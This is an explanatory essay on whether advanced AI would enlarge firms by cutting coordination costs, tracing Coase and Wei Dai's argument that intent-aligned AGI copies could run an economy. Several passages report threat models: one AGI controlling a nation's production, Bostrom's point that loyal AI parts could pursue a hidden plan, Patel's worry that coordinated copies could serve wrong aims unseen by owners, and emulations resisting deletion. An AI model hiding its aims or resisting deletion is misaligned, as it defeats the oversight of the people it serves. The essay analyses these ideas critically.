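# Whether Advanced AI Would Greatly Increase Economies of Scale and Cut the Cost of Coordination

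## Why firms grow and why they stop growing

Economies of scale, the fall in the cost of each unit as one producer makes more, are a large part of why big firms exist. Coordination costs work against them. These costs are everything people spend or lose in getting separate people, units or systems to act together, inside a firm or across firms. Economists have long held that they help to stop firms from growing without end. Whether advanced AI would let firms grow much larger depends on where these costs come from, which economists were already debating in the 1930s.

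The modern debate adds two terms to an older body of economics that doesn't depend on them. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do practically all the cognitive work that people do. An AI is intent-aligned if it tries to do what its principal wants. The principal is the person or organisation the AI works for.

### Economies of scale and scope

The simplest source of economies of scale is a fixed cost, which a producer pays once however much it makes. Suppose a publisher spends $50,000 on writing, editing and typesetting a textbook, and then $5 on printing each copy. A run of 1,000 costs $55 a copy, and a run of 100,000 costs $5.50. Machinery that comes only in large sizes has a similar effect. According to Cristiano's *Theories of the firm in England before Coase* (2015), the Cambridge economist Dennis Robertson thought the main advantage of large firms was that they could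 buy more specialised machines and keep them in use more of the time.

Learning also lowers costs. A crew that has fitted two hundred kitchens wastes less timber and time than a crew on its third. These savings depend on how much a firm has produced so far, so a long-established firm can have lower costs than a newcomer with the same current output.

Network effects fit the definition a little awkwardly. A messaging app becomes more valuable to each user as more of their friends join, but the cost of serving each user need not fall. Network effects still favour one large supplier in much the same way, and economists usually treat them alongside other economies of scale. Increasing returns is a related but stricter concept, in which output more than doubles when a producer doubles all its inputs. If input prices stay the same, spending only doubles, so the cost per unit falls.

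Economies of scope exist when it costs less to make different products in one firm than in several. A petrol station that also sells sandwiches uses the same site, till and night clerk for both.

Technical savings don't determine how large a firm should be. A corner bakery benefits from an enormous flour mill by buying flour, and the petrol station could rent a shelf to a sandwich company. Technical savings explain why somebody runs a big mill, but not whether the same people should also run the bakeries. That depends on whether it costs less to coordinate the mill and the bakeries through instructions within one firm or through purchases between separate firms.

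### Knight's question and two answers

In the preface to the 1933 reissue of *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit*, the American economist Frank Knight wrote that the chance of monopoly profit gives firms a "powerful incentive to continuous and unlimited expansion". If any competition survives, he argued, some similarly strong force must make firms less efficient at earning money as they grow. Knight doubted that economists could say much in general about that force. He thought the relation between size and efficiency was intelligible for a single plant, but mostly a matter of personality and historical accident for a whole firm. Coase (1937) quoted the passage in *The Nature of the Firm* and gave the problem its best-known form by asking why one big firm does not carry on all production.

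Austin Robinson, a Cambridge economist, had already argued in a 1931 book that management limits the size of firms. He saw no limit to how far technical efficiency could rise with size, but thought managers could handle only so much. Philip Sargant Florence, professor of commerce at Birmingham, held that the returns to larger operation had no limit, given time to reorganise. The two debated the question in the *Economic Journal* in 1934, where Robinson made his case in "The Problem of Management and the Size of Firms". Cristiano finds the quarrel rather sterile, but the two men disagreed for an interesting reason. Robinson trusted the energy of individuals over organisation, while Florence thought the managing unit was itself an organisation, whose members could divide the work of managing. If Florence was right, better management methods might keep raising the limit on firm size.

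Robinson was arguing against a common view in 1920s Britain that "rationalisation", the merging of firms into fewer and larger ones, would cure ailing industries. He and his Cambridge colleagues accepted that larger units would cut costs in Lancashire cotton, but denied that anyone could generalise from cotton to other industries. They argued mainly from the limits of human faculties and used little measurement.

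Coase's teachers had told him that prices coordinate an economy without anyone in charge, yet firms were full of managers whose job was to coordinate. His explanation was that using a market costs something. Buyers have to find out the relevant prices, then negotiate and conclude a separate contract for each exchange. *The Institutional Structure of Production* (Coase 1991), his Nobel lecture, adds inspecting the goods and settling disputes to the list. Economists now call all of these transaction costs. A company that needs an accountant's help on forty small matters a year could negotiate forty contracts, or it could sign a single contract with an accountant who agrees, for a salary, to follow instructions within certain limits. Both sides can then leave the details until they come up.

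If organising transactions inside a firm saves money, we still need to explain why any take place in the market. Coase thought that as a firm takes on more transactions, each additional one tends to cost more to organise, and the person in charge makes more mistakes about where to use people and materials. Economists of his day called both problems "diminishing returns to management". He added that a large firm may have to pay more for what it uses, for instance because able people would rather head a small business than a department in a big one. A firm therefore grows until organising one more transaction inside it costs as much as carrying it out in the open market, or as much as another firm would spend to organise it.

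Suppose every market purchase costs $40 in searching, bargaining and checking, on top of the price of the goods. Organising the first transaction inside the firm costs $10, and each further one costs $1 more than the last. If *c(n)* is the cost of organising the *n*th transaction and *m* is the cost of using the market, the firm stops growing where *c(n) = m*, which here is at the thirty-first transaction.

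- If managers learn to hold the increase to 50 cents, the firm runs to sixty-one transactions.
- If market purchases get cheaper and cost $25, it stops at sixteen.
- If all three of the original figures halve, it stops at thirty-one again.

Coase wrote that the telephone and the telegraph would tend to enlarge firms because they made it cheaper to organise work across distance. He added in a footnote that most inventions change both the cost of organising and the cost of using the market, and that if the telephone reduced the cost of using the market more, firms would shrink. Cheaper communication can therefore make firms larger or smaller. Government policy can also affect firm size. A sales tax applies to a purchase between two firms but not to the same transaction inside one, so it tends to make firms larger.

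Coase also argued that some transactions may be cheaper in a market whatever the size of the firms involved. That explains why markets exist, but a single firm could still organise everything else. Only costs that rise with a firm's size, or rising input prices, can explain why there is more than one firm. Even a firm that ran all production would face the costs of retailing, which Coase noted would disappear only if consumers gave up their freedom to choose.

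He also said that organising is harder when transactions are spread over a wide area, differ from one another, or involve prices that are likely to change. Frederick Lavington, another of the Cambridge group, had argued in 1927 that coordination costs grow with the number of different processes a firm performs, and that managers do better with a large output from a narrow range. On this view, variety is a bigger problem than size. A firm that makes a billion identical screws may be easier to run than a much smaller one that makes screws, manages hotels and insures ships.

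### Conflicting aims and missing knowledge

"Diminishing returns to management" covers two different problems. One is agency costs, the coordination costs that arise because workers and the people they work for want different things. For example, a regional sales manager whose bonus depends on volume may give large discounts in the last week of every quarter. The firm loses the margin and then pays auditors to monitor him.

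Information costs are the costs of gathering, sending, understanding and processing what others know. They remain even when everyone shares the same aims. For example, everyone at a supermarket chain may be honest and hard-working, but if nobody passes on what the manager of a seaside branch knows about a regatta that weekend, head office will send the usual amount of ice cream and the branch will sell out by noon on Saturday. Friedrich Hayek's point that knowledge of local circumstances is scattered among many people concerns these costs.

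One way to tell them apart is to imagine that everyone in the firm wants exactly what the owner wants. The discounts would stop and the firm would no longer need auditors, but the ice cream would still run out.

In practice the two overlap. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, list the refinements that economists have made to Robinson and Coase since the 1930s, including agency problems, information costs, bureaucracy and the difficulty of transferring knowledge, and describe them as overlapping. The sales manager gets away with his discounts partly because his employer cannot tell which customers would have bought anyway. With full information, the conflict of aims would cost the firm much less. Economists have built formal models of the limits to firm size based on each of the two, but evidence is needed to determine how much each contributes, and it was scarce for a long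 time. In his Nobel lecture, Coase repeated a complaint by Bengt Holmström and Jean Tirole, two leading theorists of the firm, that the field had very little evidence relative to its theory.

### Counting the links

Part of the information cost arises because the number of possible pairs of people grows faster than the headcount. In a group of *n* people, each person can deal with *n* − 1 others. Multiplying *n* by *n* − 1 counts every pair twice, so there are *n(n − 1)/2* possible pairs. Ten people make 45 pairs and a hundred people make 4,950, so a tenfold increase in headcount produces a 110-fold increase in pairs.

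The formula gives the maximum number of working relationships, and the actual number in a sizeable firm is far lower because people don't all consult one another. But it explains why a method that works for ten people in a room fails with a hundred.

The simplest remedy is a hub, where everyone deals with one coordinator. A hundred people then need only 99 links, but the coordinator has to maintain all of them. If each link takes half an hour a week, that adds up to 49.5 hours a week before the coordinator does any other work.

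A hierarchy spreads that load. If one director oversees ten managers and each manager oversees ten workers, the 111 people need only 110 of the 6,105 possible links, and nobody deals directly with more than eleven others. But a message between workers under different managers has to pass through three people, each of whom takes time over it and may drop a detail. The director also still has to handle anything that concerns several branches at once.

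In 1937, Arnold Plant, who taught Coase at the London School of Economics, granted that a firm could speed up and widen its internal contacts. But he wrote that whoever sat at the centre was "still only human" (quoted in Cristiano), and he did not believe that faster contacts would enable that person to make an endlessly growing number of decisions.

### How large the largest firms are

Even the biggest firms are small compared with the world economy. *Extreme power concentration*, a profile by the career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, gives a rule of thumb that no company earns as much as 1% of world GDP (the value of everything the world produces in a year) and no country earns more than a quarter. The profile took Walmart as the largest company by revenue, but Amazon has since overtaken it, with $716.9 billion in 2025 against Walmart's $713.2 billion, according to Fortune's *Global 500*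 (2026). Amazon's revenue was about 0.6% of world output in 2025, which the IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2026) puts at $118.2 trillion.

Even this figure overstates Amazon's share of GDP, because revenue includes the cost of goods that a firm buys from others and resells, whereas GDP counts only the value that each producer adds. The 500 largest companies together employ 70.2 million people and have revenue of $43.1 trillion, which Fortune puts at more than a third of world GDP. That share is overstated for the same reason.

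Amazon has 1.5 million workers, according to 80,000 Hours, which makes more than a trillion possible pairs. So hierarchy, helped by computers, already handles a great deal of coordination. The 0.6% figure fits Knight's guess that something strong offsets the attraction of monopoly, though coordination costs are only one possible explanation. Competition authorities also block mergers, and customers often like having several suppliers.

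The rule of thumb is now slightly off for countries. Voronoi's *The World's 50 Largest Economies by GDP in 2026*, a chart based on IMF projections, puts the United States at $31.8 trillion out of a world total of $123.6 trillion, or about 26%. Unlike Amazon's share, this one combines the output of millions of separate firms, households and public bodies. Nobody directs them as one organisation, and they coordinate much of their activity through prices.

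## The argument that copies of one AI could run much of an economy

Robinson, Coase and Plant all took it for granted that firms consist of people. In 2019 Wei Dai, a computer engineer who had been writing about advanced AI for more than a decade, dropped that assumption. As Dai argued in *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale* (2019), a short post on an AI safety forum, a company whose workers were all copies of one AGI could grow far beyond the size of today's firms. He went on to suggest that one AGI might run a whole economy more efficiently than separate firms do. The post doesn't number its steps, but the reasoning goes like this:

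1. Many industries have large economies of scale.
2. Coordination costs among people rise faster than the number of people. They offset the economies of scale, so companies grow to a certain size and then stop.
3. Most of these coordination costs arise because people in a firm have different values, and so want different things.
4. Copies of one AGI that are all intent-aligned to the chief executive don't differ in this way.
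5. A company run by such copies would therefore avoid almost all internal coordination costs and could grow much larger.
6. In the limit, an economy would produce most if one AGI, or copies of it, controlled everything.
7. Some countries will foresee this, nationalise their productive resources, put them under one AGI and outcompete countries that won't.

Dai hedged the last two steps. He considered only efficiency and output, and said merely that he saw no reason why one AGI controlling everything wouldn't be best. He wrote that the AGI in the final step might serve a supreme leader or a small, close-knit group, and that other countries might have another advantage that made up for their lower efficiency. He was describing a danger he thought people had overlooked.

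Coase's theory shows how much the argument depends on its middle steps. In the earlier example, the firm stopped at its thirty-first transaction because each one cost a dollar more to organise than the last. If copies of an AGI cut that increase to one cent, the firm would stop at the 3,001st. If they cut it to nothing, the firm would never stop. The example assumes that the cost of using the market stays at $40. Dai's post in effect does the same, since it compares AGI-run companies with human-run ones and doesn't consider how cheaply separate AGI-run companies might trade with each other.

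### What shared aims would remove

Dai lists many costs that come from differing values, including office politics, the agency costs of self-serving managers and workers, and the auditors whom firms hire to catch them. The list also includes costly signalling, as when an analyst stays late because her boss is still in the office, and "suboptimal Nash equilibria", in which nobody gains by changing course alone although everyone would gain by changing together. For example, two departments might each pad their budget requests because the other does.

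Asymmetric information, where one party knows something relevant that the other doesn't, matters most to the argument. Economists care about it because the informed party often has a reason to lie. Dai's example is a monopolist facing many buyers. If the monopolist knew what each buyer thought the product was worth, it could charge each one a penny less, and every worthwhile sale would go through. But it can't find out by asking, because buyers who expect to pay whatever they name will name a low figure. So it sets one price for everybody, and some people who would have paid more than the cost of production go without.

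Similar things happen inside firms. A warehouse manager who has forty idle forklifts may keep quiet about them, because head office would cut her budget if it knew. Head office then buys new forklifts for another site. If copies of one AGI ran both sites for the same principal, neither would gain by hiding the forklifts, and one could ask the other how many it had.

More information would have helped the sales manager's employer stop his discounts. Conversely, Dai argues that private information does much less harm when everyone has the same aims, because whoever holds it will share it on request. For this reason, he treats agency problems as a special case of asymmetric information.

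Asking still takes effort, and somebody has to know what to ask. When the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah objected that information costs would remain, Dai replied that they seemed much smaller than the costs of conflicting aims. He also borrowed a fallback argument from the economist Robin Hanson. A giant firm could let each division work like a separate company, with its own profit-and-loss account, while a chief executive looked for occasional gains from coordinating them. Such a firm would need little more internal communication than separate companies do, and Dai thought it could still beat them because its divisions would charge each other efficient prices.

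### Why two monopolies gain by merging

Those efficient prices are also one of the economies of scale in the first step. Dai observes that when monopolies in different industries merge, they can charge each other marginal cost, the cost of making one more unit. He gives no figures, but a simple example shows where the gain comes from.

Suppose one company is the only maker of marine engines and another is the only maker of boats. Each boat needs one engine, and neither product costs anything to make. Buyers want *Q* = 100 − *P* boats at a price of *P*, so at a price of 60 they buy 40.

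If the engine maker charges *w* per engine, the boat maker earns (*P* − *w*)(100 − *P*). That profit is greatest when *P* = (100 + *w*)/2, and at that price customers buy (100 − *w*)/2 boats. The engine maker sells the same number of engines and earns *w*(100 − *w*)/2, which is greatest when *w* = 50. Boats then cost 75 each, and customers buy 25. The engine maker earns 1,250 and the boat maker earns 625.

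A merged company would set its internal price for engines at zero, because an engine costs nothing to make. It would earn *P*(100 − *P*), which is greatest at a price of 50.

| | Separate monopolies | Merged company |
|---|---|---|
| Price of a boat | 75 | 50 |
| Boats sold | 25 | 50 |
| Joint profit | 1,875 | 2,500 |
| Buyers' gain (value to them minus price) | 312.5 | 1,250 |

The owners gain 625 and the buyers gain more. While the companies are separate, each adds its own margin and ignores the sales the other loses as a result.

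Companies can make this gain today, and the reason for them to stay apart is that the merged firm may be harder to run. If joining the two workforces added 800 in coordination costs, the merger would lose money. If copies of an AGI brought the figure down to 100, it would pay. The merger therefore illustrates Dai's argument well, but it depends on some conditions:

- **The products have to go together.** A boat monopoly that bought a hotel monopoly would have no engine price to correct.
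- **The companies must be unable to fix the problem by contract.** The boat maker could pay a flat fee and get its engines free. Any fee between 1,250 and 1,875 would leave both companies at least as well off as before, so merging helps only if that contract is hard to negotiate or enforce.

The merged company is also still a monopoly. At a price of 50, fifty more buyers go without a boat, even though they would have paid something for one and it costs nothing to make. Dai says that all such inefficiencies disappear once a single AGI controls the whole economy. That follows from his premises for inefficiencies among producers, but human customers would still have a reason to understate what a boat is worth to them. To avoid the inefficiency, the AGI would have to sell at cost, which a government could order it to do but a private owner might not.

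### Merging different AIs and copying one

Eleven years earlier, in *trade or merge?*, a message to a mailing list, Dai (2008) compared trading with merging for two companies that want to cooperate. If they trade, they have to bargain and enforce contracts, and they miss some good deals because of asymmetric information. If they merge, they avoid some of these problems but take on more agency costs.

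Dai thought that AIs would find merging much more attractive than companies do. Two AIs could build a third to maximise a weighted average of their utility functions, the scores that each gives to possible outcomes, and then transfer all their assets and information to it. With equal weights, if one scores an outcome at 10 and the other at 2, the new AI scores it at 6. They would have to check the new AI's aims while they built it, but they wouldn't have to keep monitoring it afterwards, as shareholders monitor managers. Dai concluded that any society of AIs might merge voluntarily until a single agent was left. He noted that this seems to treat an intelligent mind as a machine for maximising something, a view he had argued against.

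Copying one AI is less demanding than merging several. AIs that merge start with different goals, so they have to agree on how much weight each goal gets, and the goals must be ones that can be averaged. Copying needs no such compromise because it starts with a single system. According to the 2019 post, it would work even for AGIs without an explicit utility function, such as copies that are all corrigible to one person, meaning that they let that person shut them down or change them.

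In *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost*, which he wrote shortly before, Dai worried that a corrigible AI could not merge with one that wasn't corrigible in the same way. An AI that Ana can switch off and an AI that Ben can switch off can't become one system until somebody decides who can switch off the result. A thousand copies of Ana's AI don't have this problem. A person or government that had kept control of its AI could therefore coordinate copies of it on a large scale, so the 2019 argument applies to well-behaved systems as much as to rogue ones.

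Copying should also be cheap. Sotala (2012), in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, contrasted copying a digital mind with raising a human worker, which takes two or three decades. Each copy costs only the hardware to run it, so owners would keep adding copies until another one earned no more than its upkeep. *AGIs as collectives*, a later essay, likewise predicts strong incentives to copy a single trained AGI many times and to connect the copies so that they can share what they learn.

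The argument requires the copies to come from one general system. The engineer Eric Drexler has described a future of many AI services, each built for a particular task. Dai agreed that agency problems would probably arise between such services, and saw this as a reason to expect competition to push the economy from services towards AGI.

### Loyal copies of human minds

Some of Dai's argument appeared earlier in Shulman's *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010), which considered a different technology, software that imitates a particular human brain closely enough to do that person's work. Shulman used "superorganism" to mean a group of related emulations willing to sacrifice themselves for the group's shared aims.

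Such a group could save an emulation at its most alert, start a copy whenever a short task came up, and delete the copy afterwards. Shulman thought this might multiply output severalfold on jobs that take less than about an hour. The group could also train thousands or millions of copies by different methods, keep the best and delete the rest. Emulations that cared about their own survival would resist both practices.

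Shulman also explained how copies might stay loyal, which Dai's 2019 post doesn't do. The group would test a saved version exhaustively, in staged situations and by inspecting its software. Copies of that version would begin with the motives the tests found. Experience might later change those motives, so each copy would agree in advance to be deleted after a limited time, and a fresh copy would replace it.

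The paper also contains a version of Dai's final step. A country could ban superorganisms, but Shulman expected such a ban to be expensive. If economies doubled in size every few weeks, a country that allowed superorganisms might soon have most of the world's economic and military power. Other countries would then drop their bans or fall under its influence. In a talk at Oxford in January 2010, Shulman applied the idea to any software that could replace human labour, not only copied brains.

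Dai mentioned the paper in a comment under his own post and explained why he expected AGI to go further than emulations. With emulations, an employer has to choose between shared values and the best worker for each task. Suppose a firm needs a lawyer and an engineer. An emulation of Priya produces 100 units of work a day as a lawyer and 60 as an engineer, and an emulation of Tom produces 60 and 100. Two Priyas produce 160 and want the same things. Priya and Tom produce 200 but may disagree, and the firm does better with them as long as their disagreements reduce their output by less than 40. Dai thought copies of an AGI could each specialise and probably still keep the same values, in which case the firm would get 200 without the disagreements.

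In *Shulman On Superorgs*, Hanson had already argued against Shulman that the emulation that is best on average may be much worse at each task than the best emulation for that task. He doubted that specialists would keep the same values, because parts of a large system that adapt to different local circumstances may develop different values, and finding and correcting the differences could be expensive. He also thought that property rights, contracts and trade would secure most of the gains from coordination at low cost. He granted that copies doing the same kind of work would coordinate a little better, and expected this to make organisations somewhat larger, but not as large as a civilisation.

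The philosopher Nick Bostrom had already made many of Dai's points in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which asked whether the leading AI project could pull away from its rivals. Bostrom argued that bureaucracy and agency problems would hold the project back while people ran it, but that an AI's parts need not have preferences of their own. He thought an AI could therefore avoid "a sizeable chunk" of the inefficiencies that agency problems cause, which is a more cautious claim than Dai's "almost all" of the internal coordination costs. He also argued that an organisation with perfectly loyal parts could pursue a hidden plan for a long time, because it would have no disgruntled employees for a competitor to hire or bribe.

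### Patel's automated firm

Dai's argument depends on removing conflicts of aims. *What fully automated firms will look like* (Patel, 2025) describes a firm that would also have much lower information costs. Dwarkesh Patel, a podcast host, wrote the essay with help from the economic researchers Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, and put the chance that he was roughly right at 25%.

Patel's example is Google, whose chief executive, Sundar Pichai, can't oversee 200,000 employees, so he relies on some 30,000 middle managers and on reports that leave a great deal out. Patel imagines replacing the managers with copies of an AI version of Pichai, which would review every software change and conduct every negotiation according to one plan. A central AI, which he calls "mega-Sundar", would send out specialised copies and then absorb what they learned. In the supermarket example, the central AI would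 learn of the regatta in time to send more ice cream.

Patel uses "merging" to mean that copies of one system pool their knowledge, whereas the AIs in Dai's 2008 message merge their aims.

Patel expects almost no miscommunication, because copies could exchange a neural network's internal numerical representations instead of putting them into words. He offers no evidence that this would work across a firm, and one of his footnotes suggests that a firm might still want copies to put their thoughts into a few words, because doing so forces the sender to work out what matters.

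The essay also strengthens Dai's first step, because expertise becomes a fixed cost. If it costs $1 billion to train an AI that knows every system a company uses, the training cost per copy is $1 million with a thousand copies and $1,000 with a million. Human firms have to train people one at a time. They also struggle to reproduce a successful team or culture. Patel quotes the essayist Gwern Branwen, who gives this difficulty as the reason the best companies don't clone themselves and take over every market. An automated firm could copy a whole team that worked well and assign the copies to a thousand projects.

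Patel nevertheless does not go so far as to predict that one AGI would control everything. He cites Coase and expects firms to become much larger, but thinks internal planning needs an outside check, which profits and losses now provide. A firm that grew too large might keep improving its plans by its own measures while losing track of what customers wanted.

He also thinks an agency problem would get worse. The AIs running the firm would know everything about it, while shareholders would still know as little as they do now. Copies that agree perfectly with one another could still be serving the wrong aims, and their owners would find it hard to tell. Dai rules this problem out by assuming that the copies are intent-aligned.

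### The steps most open to doubt

The first two steps mostly restate the older economics of the firm. The claim that conflicting aims cause most of the costs of size is less well supported. Dai listed such costs but didn't measure them, so his list doesn't establish how large they are compared with the cost of moving and understanding information. He said he was somewhat uncertain, mainly because Hanson had written that even perfectly matched values are consistent with "quite poor coordination". Dai asked Hanson what else mattered but got no answer.

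It is also uncertain whether copies would keep the same goals. They start out identical, but a copy that spends a year on shipping contracts and one that spends it designing turbines have different experiences, which could change their values in different ways. Shulman's remedy was to delete copies often, but this would also delete what they had learned, unless the firm could extract the knowledge without the changes in values.

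Removing the costs that limit firms today makes much larger firms possible, but a single system for the whole economy is best only if no other cost starts to limit size as firms grow and nothing is lost when independent firms stop competing. Patel accepted most of the reasoning about size but rejected the claim that a single system is inevitable.

The prediction about countries depends on politics as well as efficiency, and Shah doubted that countries compete on efficiency unless they are at war or close to it. Dai at first suggested that countries limit the size of companies because monopolies make their economies less competitive, and that they would lift the limits once giant companies became efficient. He then conceded that fear of concentrated power must be part of the reason and would remain. He supported his prediction by recalling that many people in the West favoured central planning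 when the Soviet economy seemed likely to overtake theirs. He added that the episode is also a warning against using theory to predict the future, as he was doing.

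## Economic models in which AI favours larger firms and central control

Dai named the costs that shared aims would remove, but he had no way to calculate when central control would be worthwhile. In *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (2025), the economists Erik Brynjolfsson of Stanford and Zoë Hitzig of Harvard give explicit conditions, using a model of who should own a business's assets once AI can learn what its local managers know. They focus on information, whereas Dai focused on conflicting aims. They predict larger firms on average, more concentrated industries and less freedom for local managers.

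Brynjolfsson and Hitzig are responding to Hayek, who argued in 1945, during a long debate over whether a central board could plan an economy, that scattered local knowledge is a reason to let the person on the spot decide. They accept that his argument held in the past, but argue that AI able to do all human cognitive work would weaken it, because headquarters could obtain local knowledge that used to stay in people's heads and could process far more of it.

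### Why ownership affects effort

The model builds on the property-rights theory of the firm, which Sanford Grossman, Oliver Hart and John Moore set out in 1986 and 1990. The theory assumes that contracts are incomplete, because nobody can foresee and write down everything that matters. For example, a café chain can't usefully write a contract that obliges a manager to understand her neighbourhood's tastes. She will make that effort only as far as she expects to profit from it. Her profit depends on how well she can bargain later, which depends on what she owns.

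Suppose there is a headquarters and two cafés, each with a manager. Headquarters and the two managers first agree who owns the cafés. Under central ownership, headquarters owns both, and under local ownership, each manager owns the café she runs. Each party then invests effort or money at its own expense, and finally they produce and divide the proceeds.

They divide them by the Shapley value, a rule from game theory that pays each party its average contribution over every order in which the parties could join the group. Three parties can join in six orders. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also assume that the two managers can't team up without headquarters. Take one manager, Mei:

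- In three of the six orders she joins before headquarters, and contributes only what she can do alone.
- In one order she joins straight after headquarters and before the other manager.
- In two orders she joins last and completes the group.

Her reward for extra effort is therefore 1/2 of what that effort yields when she works alone, plus 1/6 of what it yields when she works with headquarters, plus 1/3 of what it yields in the full group.

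The smaller groups are hypothetical and only determine how much each party gets. All three parties work together whoever owns the cafés, but each keeps only part of what its effort produces and so makes too little effort. The better ownership arrangement is the one that gives the stronger incentives.

### The condition for central ownership

The comparison depends on two parameters. The coordination multiplier, λ, is the yield from an extra unit of effort when the group controls both cafés, divided by the yield when it controls only one. If λ is 1, coordination adds nothing. The local autonomy parameter, α, is the share of the yield on her effort, between 0 and 1, that a manager could still get in her own café without headquarters.

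Let *v* be what a little more effort by Mei yields when she works with headquarters and they have only her café. The term for the full group is the same under either arrangement, so it drops out. Under central ownership headquarters brings both cafés to its dealings with Mei, but she has nothing to fall back on, which leaves her λ*v*/6. Under local ownership she gets *v*/6 from working with headquarters and α*v*/2 from what she could do alone. Central ownership motivates her more if

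λ/6 > 1/6 + α/2, or λ > 1 + 3α.

Under Proposition 1, if a manager could get a fifth of the yield by herself (α = 0.2), central ownership is better whenever λ exceeds 1.6. If she could get nothing by herself, any gain from coordination is enough to make central ownership better.

The condition is sufficient for central ownership to be better, but not necessary, because in this version of the model headquarters always has more reason to invest when it owns both cafés. With λ at 1.4, the managers would work less hard under central ownership, but headquarters might make up for it by building a much better ordering system. The formula therefore can't show that local ownership is better.

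### How AI enters the model

Proposition 1 does not depend on AI. Coordination would have favoured central ownership in 1950 too, and Brynjolfsson and Hitzig use Hayek's point to explain why so much control stayed local. They treat a café and the knowledge of how to run it as two assets, each useless without the other. If the knowledge is inalienable, meaning that only the manager can hold it, a headquarters that owns both cafés gets nothing from the second one unless its manager takes part. When headquarters deals with Mei, only her café can operate, so the multiplier disappears. Headquarters has the same incentive to invest under central or local ownership, but Mei loses her fallback if she gives up her café. According to Proposition 2, local ownership is therefore better, however large λ is.

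Brynjolfsson and Hitzig describe three ways AI can make this knowledge transferable. It makes written records easier to search and use. It extracts know-how that people can't easily explain, for example from call transcripts or recordings of where skilled workers look. It also finds patterns that no person could have listed, such as signs of fraud in millions of payments. Once headquarters can acquire the knowledge along with the café, Proposition 1 applies again. In a business with λ = 2 and α = 0.2, managers should own the cafés until their knowledge becomes transferable, after which headquarters should own them.

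Headquarters also has to be able to use what it learns. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig extend the model to *N* managers and assume that headquarters can process only *K* of the *N* assets. It realises the coordination gain on those *K* alone. Proposition 3 states that, if the managers are alike, central ownership is better when

λ > (*N*/*K*) × (1 + α(*N* + 1)/(*N* − 1)).

With two managers and no limit on processing, this reduces to 1 + 3α. With a hundred managers, the value that λ has to exceed is:

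| Assets headquarters can process | α = 0 | α = 0.2 | α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 12.0 | 15.1 |
| 50 | 2 | 2.4 | 3.0 |
| 100 | 1 | 1.2 | 1.5 |

At *K* = 10 and α = 0.2, coordination would have to make effort twelve times as productive to guarantee that central ownership is better. At *K* = 100, a gain of just over 20% is enough. Proposition 3 gives only a sufficient condition, so central ownership may also be better at lower values of λ.

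Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect AI to raise *K* steeply. Models available when they wrote could take in hundreds of pages at once, in some cases up to a couple of thousand, and look up more in outside databases. But *K* is measured in assets, and the work of coordinating them may grow faster than their number. If headquarters had to check every pair of cafés for clashing decisions, doubling *K* would require about four times as much processing.

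### Assumptions behind the thresholds

The high threshold at *K* = 10 comes partly from comparing only two arrangements. Headquarters owns either all hundred cafés or none, and if it owns them all, it can't make proper use of ninety. A real chain would own the ten it could handle and leave the rest to franchisees, and by the formula's logic each of those ten would need a λ of only about 1.2. In workshop slides with the same title as the paper, Hitzig and Brynjolfsson (2025) describe this more gradual process, in which more knowledge moves to the centre as *K* rises. Processing capacity then determines how much headquarters should own, rather than whether it should own anything.

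The model also uses the same λ regardless of which assets headquarters combines or how many it already has. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig call this assumption "quite strong" and suggest reading λ as a lower bound on the gains. That reading is reasonable for a hundred similar cafés, but less so for a café and a shipyard, where the gain may be close to zero.

A less visible assumption contributes more to the low threshold at *K* = 100. Proposition 3 applies the multiplier to the smaller groups only under central ownership. Suppose forty managers who own their cafés have already joined headquarters when Mei arrives with hers. The group now has forty-one cafés to coordinate, but the formula calculates the value of her effort as if hers were the only one. If such groups also earned the multiplier, and headquarters could process everything, the condition for central ownership to motivate managers more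 would become λ > 1 + α*N*(*N* + 1)/2. The threshold for two managers would still be 1 + 3α, but for a hundred managers with α = 0.2 it would be 1,011 instead of 1.2.

This is because one owner among a hundred can do little to disrupt coordination among the other ninety-nine, so headquarters gains little by taking her café. Central ownership could still be better in this version, but only because headquarters would invest more. I therefore put more weight on the direction of Proposition 3 than on its numbers.

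The result also depends on the ban on managers teaming up. With α = 0.2, if two café owners could coordinate with each other as well as headquarters coordinates them, but still lacked everything else it provides, the threshold in Proposition 1 would rise from 1.6 to 1.75. If together they could replace headquarters completely, no value of λ would satisfy the condition. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig defend the central hub partly because it reduces the number of links and contracts needed. A hub can also punish a manager by cutting her off from the whole network, whereas another manager can withhold only her own assets. AI that made contracts cheap to write and enforce would weaken both advantages.

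### Which way the knowledge moves

Avi Goldfarb, an economist at the University of Toronto, objects in a published comment, *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, that people at headquarters have much knowledge that is hard to explain. A franchise's head office knows about marketing and supply chains, while the franchise manual already spells out many of a branch's decisions. AI could give a restaurant owner the demand forecasts and stock planning that used to require a large company, and she might then leave the chain.

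Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that this can happen, but they expect strong links between assets to favour central control anyway. The outcome probably differs by industry. A burger chain has little local knowledge left to collect and a lot of central knowledge that could leak. A lift-repair company may depend on what its technicians have learned about particular buildings, and has more to gain from collecting that knowledge.

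In the simpler model in the slides, which has one entrepreneur and one headquarters, the entrepreneur should own the business if knowledge can't be transferred. If it can, the better owner depends on whose investment matters more. Transferable knowledge therefore removes an argument for local ownership but doesn't show that central ownership is better.

Goldfarb also expects AI to spread quickly, and notes that 40% of American adults under 65 were using generative AI by late 2024. He finds that the paper gives no specific reason why more advanced AI would spread less widely. If local managers also have advanced AI, they can do more without headquarters, which raises α. An increase in α from 0.2 to 0.6 would raise the threshold in Proposition 1 from 1.6 to 2.8.

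The model changes more if AI replaces the managers. Local ownership's one advantage in the model is that it motivates people who work for their own gain. Intent-aligned copies of an AGI wouldn't need to own a café to run it carefully, so this advantage would vanish, much as Dai's argument implies. But central ownership also works in the model partly by motivating managers, and that benefit would vanish too. Only headquarters' own incentive to invest would remain, and the model barely covers it.

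### Limits that Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig discuss three forces that could keep control dispersed. AI may fail to capture some knowledge, such as physical skill or what to do in very rare situations. Even an economy run entirely by AI would need some local decisions, because signals take time to travel and a rover on Mars can't wait for instructions from Earth. Competition law, licensing rules or a preference for human judges and doctors could also block centralisation that would otherwise be efficient.

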